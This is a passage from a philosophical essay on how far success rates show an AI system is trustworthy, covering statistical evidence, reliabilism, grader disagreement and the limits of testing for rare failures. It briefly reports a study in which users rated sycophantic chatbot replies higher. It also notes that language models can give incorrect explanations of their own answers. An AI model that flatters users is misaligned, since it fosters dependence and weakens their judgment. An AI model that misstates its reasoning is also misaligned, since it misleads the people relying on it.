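*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the bus case. In one, the company owns about 70% of the buses. In the other, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of the company's. Courts accept the witness but usually not the market share, although about 30 in 100 findings based on either would be wrong.

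They explain the difference by what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. If another company's bus had caused the crash, the witness would probably have said something else, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same.

By this standard, most diagnostic models are more like the witness, because their output depends on the scan. A program that always answers "healthy" is more like the market share, because it would give the same answer whether or not the patient was ill. A model that finds every ill patient may have the same overall success rate, but its "healthy" answers are sensitive. Testers can show the difference by reporting success rates for ill and healthy patients separately. The Blue Bus case is therefore a better argument against a single overall success rate than against success rates in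 general.

Separate rates would not have exposed the Covid model's flaw, though, if the test images came from the same two collections. The model would have done well on both groups because the space above the shoulders differed between them. To find the flaw, a tester has to change the lungs in the images and keep the background the same.

### What robustness adds

Vandenburgh's test for knowledge is a condition that philosophers call safety, which here has nothing to do with harm. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. For an algorithm's output in situation *w*, this means that the output is true in every situation *w′* where the algorithm gives the same output and

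d(*w*, *w′*) < ε,

where d is the distance between two situations and ε is the limit for counting them as similar.

No one has a satisfactory formula for d. Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because a patient standing a few centimetres to the left changes the pixels greatly even though the situation is nearly the same. Researchers can still test for safety without a formula. DeGrave and co-authors created images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. This suggests that some of its correct Covid diagnoses were unsafe, since it might have given the same answer if the patient had been healthy. The robustness scores for AI agents are less specific, because they compare total successes before and after a change.

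Safety does not require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant input *y*, which is 0 or 1 too, and it calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*,

then answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. If *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and if *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant input affects the calculation but never the answer, so the answers are safe.

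A model doesn't have to withstand every possible trick, either. Vandenburgh points out that someone could fool human eyes by dressing up mules as zebras, but people who see a zebra at an ordinary zoo still know it is a zebra. The errors that matter are the ones likely to occur where the model is used. Suppose a model labels both Covid and SARS as Covid. In a hospital with almost no SARS, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients, a third of its Covid diagnoses are wrong, and even the correct ones are unsafe.

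### The reliabilist answer

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe a version for software called computational reliabilism. Under this version, people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works, provided that it produces scientifically valid outputs more often than not, a condition that a success rate of 51% would meet if taken literally.

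A good record alone does not make an algorithm reliable on this view. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs in most cases. A model that got its first 20 scans right by luck would have the record without the propensity. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence for reliability:

- technical performance, including how developers collected the data and validated the model
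- how well the algorithm incorporates established scientific theories and principles
- whether its outputs survive debate among scientists and other communities.

Durán and Pozzi illustrate the third with the company BenevolentAI's system that identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi think such disputes can strengthen the justification for believing an output.

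A computational reliabilist could therefore also reject the Covid model, since no medical theory links the disease to the space above a patient's shoulders. But reliabilists object to relying on the wrong feature only because it is a sign that the model will fail, whereas Vandenburgh thinks such reliance can prevent knowledge even if the model rarely fails.

Durán and Pozzi also argue that checking a model's reasons is difficult, because a tool that highlights the features behind a diagnosis is itself software and may be wrong. Checking that tool with a second one raises the same doubt. This is a serious problem for explanations, but less so for tests like DeGrave's, which compare a model's answers on altered images with the known truth.

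Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two weaknesses in their own view. A cancer model that classifies one sick patient as healthy still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether her doctors are entitled to keep relying on it. Researchers also seldom have all the relevant evidence, so they may give too much weight to the few indicators they have. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few" and leave open how many indicators are enough.

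Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies reliabilism to people's confidence in a system as a whole. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a company installs copies of a model in many hospitals, and each copy has a 90% chance of still meeting its minimum standard a year later. A doctor with a credence of 0.9 that her hospital's copy is trustworthy is then exactly right, but she may have guessed. Her credence is justified only if it comes from an assessment process that tends to produce credences *c* close to the objective probability *r*:

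|*c* − *r*| ≤ ε.

Ferrario measures the reliability of the process by averaging a score such as 1 − |*c* − *r*| over many credences and dividing by 1 + ε, where ε is the tolerance. If *r* is 0.9 and three doctors have credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average score is about 0.83. A tolerance of 0.1 accepts two of the three credences and gives a reliability of 0.76. A tolerance of 0.4 accepts all three but gives a reliability of only 0.60. Because a more lenient tolerance lowers the result for the same credences, researchers who compare processes should use the same tolerance for all of them.

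This account correctly distinguishes between a model being good and having good reason to think it is good. It does not establish what the doctor should believe about one scan, because a 90% chance that the model meets its standard is not a 90% chance that this answer is right. But credences do let the doctor avoid premise 1, since she can be 95% confident in a diagnosis without claiming to know it.

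### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, object that reliabilism is concerned with the number of errors but not their nature. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI that is right in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI classifies the patient as ineligible. A reliabilist who looks only at the error rates has to say that the AI's answer is better justified.

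Rathkopf and Heinrichs disagree, using an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In it, a man called Roger is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes, but occasionally he labels a cube as something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such a mistake would undermine people's confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are justified.

A strange error, as they define it, is caused by something in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and people who knew the right answer would find the error radically wrong. In their medical example, an AI that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some inscrutable pattern in a scan.

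Such errors are hard to anticipate because people expect mix-ups between things that seem similar to them. A doctor who reviews a colleague's diagnoses knows which diseases look alike and can check those cases most carefully. A model may group diseases quite differently, and the reviewer can see nothing in the scan that signals a likely error. The "8 out of 10 correct" complaint about crew-planning software was similar, because users could not tell which outputs were wrong.

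However, none of this makes the AI's answer less likely to be right. If the oncologist and the AI make their mistakes independently, the AI alone is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases and the oncologist alone in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%, so the AI is right in about 84% of their disagreements. The chemotherapy example also has only two possible answers, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that an error can be radical in such cases. Strange errors are a better reason not to assume that a doctor's usual checks will catch a model's mistakes.

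Humphreys suggests using only models whose answers are never more than a set distance from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no amount of testing can prove a model meets this limit, and that the rule could exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones. For example, a model might make nine ordinary errors and one strange error per 1,000 cases, while its replacement makes 50 ordinary errors. The replacement would be better only if the strange error did more harm than 41 ordinary ones.

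Vandenburgh doubts that strange errors are unique to machines. A driver who mistakes a papier-mâché façade for a barn is also badly wrong about what the object is made of. He thinks what matters is how likely people are to encounter such errors.

### Acting on bare statistics

People often act on statistics about a group without knowing anything more about the individual. If one in ten young drivers makes a claim each year, and the average claim is £5,000, an insurer can cover its expected costs by charging each of them £500. It can do this without believing or alleging that any particular driver will crash.

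Medical screening is similar. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test flags 18 of them along with 49 healthy people. Only 18 of the 67 people flagged, or 27%, are ill. On this evidence, a doctor should not believe that any particular one of them is ill, but she is right to call them all back for a more accurate test.

Both decisions leave the question about the individual open. Ross notes in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that people can act on hedged beliefs such as "probably guilty", but a court must treat someone as either guilty or not guilty. Blame also seems to matter. In one of Ross's examples, 100 televisions are carried out of a shop during a riot, 99 of them stolen, and the police stop a man carrying one. Many people would not convict him on that evidence, even though the probability that he is guilty is 99%.

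Enoch and colleagues think knowledge should not matter in law for its own sake, and they use incentives to justify courts' reluctance to rely on statistical evidence. If market share were enough for liability, the Blue Bus Company would have to pay whether or not its bus had caused the crash, so it would gain less from driving carefully. This reason does not apply to diagnosis, because incentives do not affect whether a patient has a tumour.

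Even drastic medical treatment does not always require knowledge. Doctors give antibiotics for suspected sepsis before they are sure, because waiting could kill the patient. Vandenburgh could reply that the doctors do know that sepsis is likely enough to treat. In that case, a model only has to give them a well-founded probability.

Much of the Blue Bus objection also disappears once the probability is better specified. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses a similar case about taxis and points out that a company's share of the vehicles is not by itself an estimate of the chance that it caused the injury. If the Blue Bus Company drives 80% of the miles but its rivals have five times as many crashes per mile, the probability that a Blue Bus caused the crash is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 5), or about 44%. The same reasoning applies to the SARS example. Vandenburgh himself suggests that a possible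 error is close enough to matter when its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold, so safety also depends partly on probability.

It is difficult to decide how specific the class of cases used to measure reliability should be. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that almost no AI system would be reliable if every possible input counted. He cites software that classified gender from photographs and was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65% of the time for the group it served worst. But the class can also be too narrow. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them is right about 2 × 2, and would be perfectly reliable if that were the only case that counted. Similarly, if a model always gives the same answer to the same scan, its success probability for that scan is either 0 or 1, and the doctor doesn't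 know which.

Buijsman proposes counting cases whose inputs differ from the actual input in plausible ways, and in which the model gives, or should give, a similar kind of answer. For the Covid model, those cases would include patients with more or less space above their shoulders, so its success rate would fall. He notes that this resembles the safety condition but is less strict, because it allows some errors among similar cases.

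A better-specified probability answers only part of the objection. Enoch and colleagues describe someone who holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before she sees the result, she does not know that she has lost, even though the probability is exact. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, even if the chance of a mistake is also one in a million. Anyone who accepts premise 1 must therefore conclude that no success rate is high enough on its own. But if a model made one error in a million similar scans and a hospital's doctors made more, rejecting the model for that reason would harm patients.

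The lottery example better supports seeking more evidence when it is available. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes that users should be able to find out what evidence supports a claim and how strongly. If a chatbot answers a question about a drug's side effects and links to the clinical trial, a doctor can read the trial instead of relying on the chatbot's success rate. The chatbot's own explanation is a poor substitute for the trial, because language models can act correctly while giving incorrect explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this to being right by luck.

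## Who decides which output is desired, and in which context

A success rate depends on what the testers count as a success and which cases they include, and readers can't infer either choice from the number alone. If a supplier reports that a model is right 95% of the time, a critic can reply that p(*x*, *c*) was undefined until someone made those choices. The figure reflects the testers' decisions as well as the system's performance.

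### One system, several scores

Many requests have more than one acceptable answer. If D is the set of desired outputs, the success probability is

p(*x*, *c*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *c*), summed over every output *y* in D.

The system determines the probabilities P(*y* | *x*, *c*), but a person has to choose D. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, use the example of an image generator given the request "Show me a grilled cheese". Suppose it draws a toasted sandwich on white bread 60% of the time, a toasted sandwich on rye 30% of the time, an uncooked sandwich 8% of the time, and two slices of bread around a kitten 2% of the time. For someone who wants any toasted cheese sandwich, the success probability is 0.9. For a café owner who wants a picture of her rye sandwich but forgot to mention the bread, it is 0.3.

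Different people may also want different things from the same output. Suppose an online pharmacy's assistant handles 100 requests for antibiotics. The patients want the drug, and the pharmacy wants to make a sale and have answers to the required safety questions on record. The health authority wants antibiotics to go only to patients who need them, because unnecessary use breeds resistant bacteria that can harm other people.

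| What the assistant did | Requests | Success for the patient | Success for the pharmacy | Success for the health authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed, needed, questions asked | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prescribed, not needed, questions asked | 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prescribed, not needed, questions skipped | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Refused, not needed | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| Refused, needed | 5 | No | No | No |
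| Success rate | 100 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

A developer could raise the patients' score to 100% by prescribing to everyone, but the health authority's score would then fall to 30%.

Letting users decide which output is desired can cause problems because they sometimes want something harmful. If a man asks a chatbot to find the new address of a former partner who is hiding from him, he would consider a refusal a failure, while she would consider it a success. In a less obvious case, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher on average than that of other replies. A test based on users' ratings would therefore favour a flattering model, even though the study links such flattery to dependence on AI and weaker intentions to help others.

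Chien and Danks treat trustworthiness as relative to a person's values and the context of use. On their account, the pharmacy's assistant could be trustworthy for a patient but not for the health authority. This describes the disagreement accurately, but a regulator deciding whether to approve or ban the assistant still needs to choose a standard.

Simion and Kelp would take the standard from the assistant's function, but people may also disagree about what that function is. Ferrario (2025) explains in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that some philosophers think designers' intentions determine what an artefact is for, while others look to the practices and goals of its users.

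Someone who knows what they want still has to turn it into something a computer can count. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) identifies two steps where this can go wrong: translating a real-world goal into a goal for the available data, and translating that second goal into a mathematical problem. The health authority wants less resistance, but its records may show only whether a laboratory later found bacteria. The authority then has to decide how to score patients who had no laboratory test.

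### How far graders agree

Graders seldom disagree about short factual answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently compared 400 short answers with reference answers. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They disagree much more about open-ended answers. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's reply met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments across 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Nearly all the cases had two graders. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two graders who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would split on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed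 more often than chance would predict. If every case had exactly two graders, both would judge the criterion met in about 66% of cases, and at least one would in about 88%. A developer could defend either figure as the success rate.

Missing information seems to be one cause of the disagreement. The physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they split on 13.4%, almost the same. They apparently found it harder to agree on a good reply when they did not know enough about the patient than when medicine had not settled the question.

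However, this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because individual physicians judge inconsistently, but this can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and, for one borderline type of abnormality, repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

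In other cases, each expert consistently applies a different standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists first practised with the rating scale together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than on attention disorders, although a bad reply about suicide could do far more harm.

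The psychiatrists' scores differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5, while another gave every reply a 3, 4 or 5. If 3 is the pass mark, the replies have a success rate of at most 8% by the first psychiatrist's scores and 100% by the second's.

In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that no expert holds. They chose only three psychiatrists, with different specialties and approaches, so their study cannot establish how common such disagreements are. It does show that qualified people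 can disagree this much after training on a detailed scale.

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, which makes grading cheaper, but someone still has to choose the standard. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models on 50 open-ended cases each and found that their apparent order changed when each model was scored without the judge from its own provider. The ranking by the full panel of four judges stayed the same when any one judge was dropped. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of how models interview patients, changing the judge also left the ranking broadly the same. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first under every judge except Gemini 3.5 Flash, which put Claude Opus 5.5 first. A hospital can therefore rely on such tests more for learning roughly which models are better than for deciding whether a model meets a 95% threshold.

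### Which cases to count

Suppose everyone accepts the same standard. A diagnostic model is right on 99% of scans from most patients, but on only 59% of scans from the one patient in ten who has had lung surgery. Its overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

A hospital that wants to predict its total number of errors should use the overall success rate, 95%. Among 1,000 patients, it can expect 50 errors, 41 of them among the 100 who have had surgery. A patient who has had surgery should use the success rate for that group, 59%, because the overall rate comes mostly from people whose scans are easier to read.

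But 59% may not be the right figure for her either. Suppose her hospital used a new scanner, and the model is right on 98% of scans from it. Only three earlier patients had both the surgery and the new scanner, and the model was right about two of them. The figure for her could therefore be 59%, 98% or 67%. The 67% comes from the patients most like her, but three patients are too few for a reliable estimate, and no earlier patient matches her in every respect.

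This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases over which someone counts successes. The problem arises when an individual belongs to two classes with different success rates and neither class contains the other, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025). The surgery patients and the new scanner's patients are two such classes.

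Many philosophers regarded this as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that it also affects the other main interpretations, at least in the versions informative enough to guide decisions. He separated the question of what probabilities are from the question of which one to use. He answered the first by saying that a probability is always relative to a condition, so the patient has no single true probability and the three figures do not conflict. The notation p(*x*, *c*) reflects this, since it has no value until someone supplies *x* and *c*. But Hájek conceded that the second question remains, because the patient still has to decide which condition should guide her.

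Roth and Tolbert show that data can help more when someone makes predictions about many people. Suppose two statisticians each write a formula for estimating the chance that the diagnostic model is right about a patient. For 1,000 patients, the first formula gives 90% and the second gives 70%. The statisticians can treat those patients as a new reference class and count how often the model was right. Whatever the result, at least one formula is off by ten percentage points or more, and correcting it makes its predictions more accurate overall. They can then look for another group on which the formulas disagree.

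This process has to end, like the corrections in multicalibration. In one of Roth and Tolbert's illustrations, about 34,000 cases are enough to make two reasonably good formulas agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. This figure ignores constant factors, so it indicates only the scale of the data required.

Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the result does not settle the question for one patient. She may be among the 5% on whom the formulas still disagree. The formulas can also agree and both be wrong. If both predict 95% for everyone, they never disagree, and the procedure has nothing to correct. The poor results after lung surgery will be found only if someone checks that group, as the work on calibration within groups also requires.

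### Tendency, frequency or belief

The choice of reference class matters partly because people mean different things by "probability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes several interpretations, three of which could apply to p(*x*, *c*).

On the frequency reading, a success probability of 59% means that the model is right in 59% of the cases in some class. This is the easiest reading to test, but it gives no probability for an individual case. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this, holding that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. The frequency in a small class can also mislead. A coin that lands heads on its only toss has a frequency of 100%, but one toss doesn't show that it always lands heads.

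A second reading treats probability as a propensity, or tendency, to produce a certain result. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought a die's propensities belonged to the die itself, much as a habit belongs to a person. Karl Popper assigned them to the whole arrangement for throwing it. For AI, Peirce's version would make trustworthiness a property of the model alone, while Popper's would make it a property of the model in its context. Defining trustworthiness as success probability is closer to Popper's version, because a model can have a different p in each hospital. Critics of both versions object that calling something a propensity reveals little about what it is. Testers can estimate a propensity only by counting results over repeated trials, so they still have to choose which cases to include.

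Probability can also mean an observer's degree of belief. A doctor who knows only that the model is right 95% of the time may be 95% confident in its answer, while a colleague who knows about the surgery is 59% confident. Neither has made an error in reasoning. But if p is a belief, it depends on what the doctor knows as well as on the system. Bauer avoids this by calling the person's estimate trust and the objective probability trustworthiness.

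Calling the probability a belief also does not settle what the belief should be. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that switching from tendencies to beliefs does not solve the problem of individual cases, because we still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief. The doctor has to choose between the surgery figure and the scanner figure whether she calls the probability a tendency or a belief.

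The three readings differ most sharply for a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input and settings. Once the scan, the settings and the correct diagnosis are fixed, p(*x*, *c*) is 1 or 0. The surgery patient's 59% must therefore be either an average over other people's scans or a measure of what her doctor does not know, rather than the model's tendency to be right about her scan.

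By contrast, a language model that chooses its words partly at random may answer the same question correctly on 80 of 100 runs, and 0.8 is then its tendency in that one case. Even this depends on what *c* includes. Software usually generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. If *c* includes the seed and everything else that affects the calculation, the output is fixed and p is again 1 or 0. Leaving the seed out is also a choice, though a sensible one because chatbot users don't know it.

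A supplier can remove the randomness that users see by storing one answer to each question. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.8. If the model samples a new answer each time, about 200 people will get a wrong one. If the supplier samples one answer and stores it, there is an 80% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 20% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of errors is the same, but people cannot discover a stored error by asking again or comparing answers. Chien and Danks add that users may take a fixed answer for the only correct one.

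They also consider letting users control the amount of randomness. A single control would be too crude, because it would affect both how the system interprets "sandwich" and how large a sandwich it draws. Separate controls for every kind of variation would overwhelm most people.

They propose redefining a stochastic system by the variation that matters to its user. Variation in the bread does not count if the user only wants a picture of a toasted sandwich, but variation the user cannot explain counts even if the system is deterministic. Their example is a sandwich-making robot whose user does not know that it stops working at high temperatures. Suppose it stops above 35 °C, and the kitchen is that hot on one day in ten. To a cook who doesn't know the limit, the robot seems to fail at random 10% of the time, but a cook who knows it and has a thermometer can predict every failure.

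This explains why two people can assign different probabilities to the same machine, but it is less helpful for measurement. Chien and Danks want to model the values of users and of everyone who shaped the system, and compare them. But they acknowledge that people may not know all their own values and may change them, so a tester would still have to decide which values to measure.

### Writing the choices down in advance

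Defenders of success probability can reply that every rival measure requires the same choices. A calibration score depends on which answers count as right and which cases are tested. Measures of appropriate reliance depend on a judgment of whether the advice was good. Engineers have long required reliability claims to include the operating conditions. So p(*x*, *c*) is undefined without a standard and a context, but a tester can publish both before the test begins.

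For the diagnostic model, the statement might name the two scanners and limit the claim to adults. It could define success as agreement with the patient's confirmed diagnosis a year later and name the hospital committee that chose this standard. It could also require separate results for patients who have had lung surgery. A supplier could not then choose the standard after seeing the results, and anyone who preferred a different standard could recalculate the score. For the pharmacy's assistant, the tester could publish all three success rates and name the party whose standard each one uses.

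This reply works well when people can agree on a standard and check it, which is possible even for some sensitive subjects. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) presents criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to users who show symptoms of psychosis. People who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. The study leaves rating by specialists to future work, so this agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that most psychiatrists would accept them.

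A written rule about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI would similarly have removed much of the gap between the two psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, but only by adopting one psychiatrist's view. Writing a standard down helps because it makes the choice visible and lets others object to it, but it does not show that the choice was right.

Context is harder to write down. Twenty circumstances that can each be present or absent have 1,048,576 combinations, so a test of 10,000 cases would leave at least 99% of them untested. Most combinations may not matter, but testers have to know which ones do. The developers of the sandwich robot would list the temperature only if they already suspected that heat was a problem. Details of the test itself can also matter. In *KlinikeBench*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first when GPT-5.4 mini played the patient, but Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for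 first when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patient. Some of that change may be random, because switching the patient model required new conversations.

Neither the system nor the grader can see some of the relevant context. The strict psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that the risk of a reply depends on how isolated the user is, whom they might consult and what they will do next. These facts may not appear in the conversation. The same reply might help a person who has a doctor's appointment tomorrow and harm someone who has nobody to turn to. A tester could define *c* to include these facts, but could not measure p(*x*, *c*) from the conversation alone.

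A tester can avoid having to list circumstances by drawing a random sample from real use. The sample will contain common circumstances in roughly the right proportions, including ones that nobody thought to name. If graders can tell which outputs succeeded, it gives a fair estimate of the average success rate for the period it covers. But a person in unusual circumstances would need the success rate for people like her instead of the average, and the tester can calculate that only after identifying what sets her apart.

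## How much testing can show about rare failures

A few hundred cases from real use are enough to estimate the rate of a common failure. If the diagnostic model is wrong about one scan in 20, a test on 300 scans will turn up about 15 errors. When failures are much rarer, the tester may see none, and then has to work out how much a test without errors shows about the failure rate.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *q* on each test and that the tests are independent. It gets through *n* tests without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

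(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one needs about 474,000 tests in total to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Grading mistakes also start to matter, because graders who wrongly fail one good output in 1,000 will produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 tests.

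### Software that must almost never fail

Testing aviation software raises the same problem. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is fewer than one per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets this target. By the 3/*n* rule, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

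One popular way to avoid such long testing was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agreed on. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without testing for about as long as before. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already reported evidence against independence. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

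Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record says about the future. If every failure rate seems equally likely before testing, then after *n* successes

P(the next *m* tests also succeed) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is therefore about one half, and the chance that the next 9,000 will be is about 10%. Someone who wants to be confident that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, after testing it for a few thousand hours, must have been nearly that confident before the testing began.

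Aircraft software may well be as good as its makers hope, and neither paper claims it is unsafe, but testing alone cannot show that it is that good before the aircraft flies. The driver-assistance architect's target of one failure in 100 million hours has the same problem. Showing that a system meets it would take 300 million hours without a failure, which is what a million cars drive in a year at 300 hours each. So the company would have the evidence only about a year after selling the cars.

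### Miles on the road

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

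Showing an improvement is much harder. The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the better cars about 96. A smaller difference could too easily be due to chance.

Companies have since collected much of this evidence by carrying passengers. In a 2025 study, researchers at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes in which someone appeared to be seriously injured. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, though it comes from the company itself and combines results from successive software versions.

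These 56.7 million miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, so cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing none. Cars with fewer serious crashes will probably also kill fewer people, but this assumes that their crashes turn deadly about as often as human drivers' crashes do. A software fault could make them turn deadly more often. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software then treated the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

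### Using what people knew before the tests

Testers usually have some evidence about a program before they test it. They may know that the developers followed a strict process, or that someone has proved part of the program correct. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can credibly provide. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed, requires only some of these probabilities to be specified and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

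Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a program contains no fault that could cause a certain failure. If it does contain one, its failure rate could be anything. The worst case is a rate barely above the target *q*, because a program like that misses the target but is the likeliest of those that do to pass the tests. After *n* successes, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the target is then at least

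θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ).

An assessor who starts at θ = 0.9 needs about 75,000 clean tests to reach 95% confidence in a target of 1 in 100,000. One who starts at 0.5 needs 294,000, and a sceptic who starts at 0.1 needs 514,000. Here 95% is the probability that the program meets the target, whereas the 3/*n* limit is based only on how surprising the test record would be if the program missed the target.

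The reduction in testing comes entirely from the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who starts at 0.95 needs no tests, so the choice of 0.9 deserves as much scrutiny as the test results. A single failure would also invalidate the argument, because it would prove that a fault exists.

It might be defensible to be 90% sure that a small controller will never fail (θ = 0.9), but nobody should be that sure about a language model. The method also works if the assessor believes only that the failure rate is very low. If the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most half the target, about 150,000 tests without a failure are enough. For a language model, that confidence would probably have to come from other tests.

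### Test cases that differ from real ones

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a new kind of implant, and the diagnostic model is wrong about half of those patients' scans. These patients alone produce an overall failure rate of 1 in 20,000. A random sample of 300,000 current scans would include about 30 of them and reveal about 15 errors. But if the testers use an archive from before the implant existed, the model could pass all 300,000 tests. The rule would then give a limit of 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, and passing a larger archive would push the limit even further below the true rate.

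Repeating a test on the same inputs adds less evidence than testing new ones. A thousand runs on ten scans are closer to ten tests than to a thousand, because a model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again. Attackers cause a worse problem, because an input that appears once in a billion ordinary requests can become common once someone finds that it makes the system fail and publishes it.

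After an update, earlier test results may also no longer predict how the system performs in use. Pan and colleagues recommend repeating any tests the change might affect, but for a language model it is hard to tell which those are.

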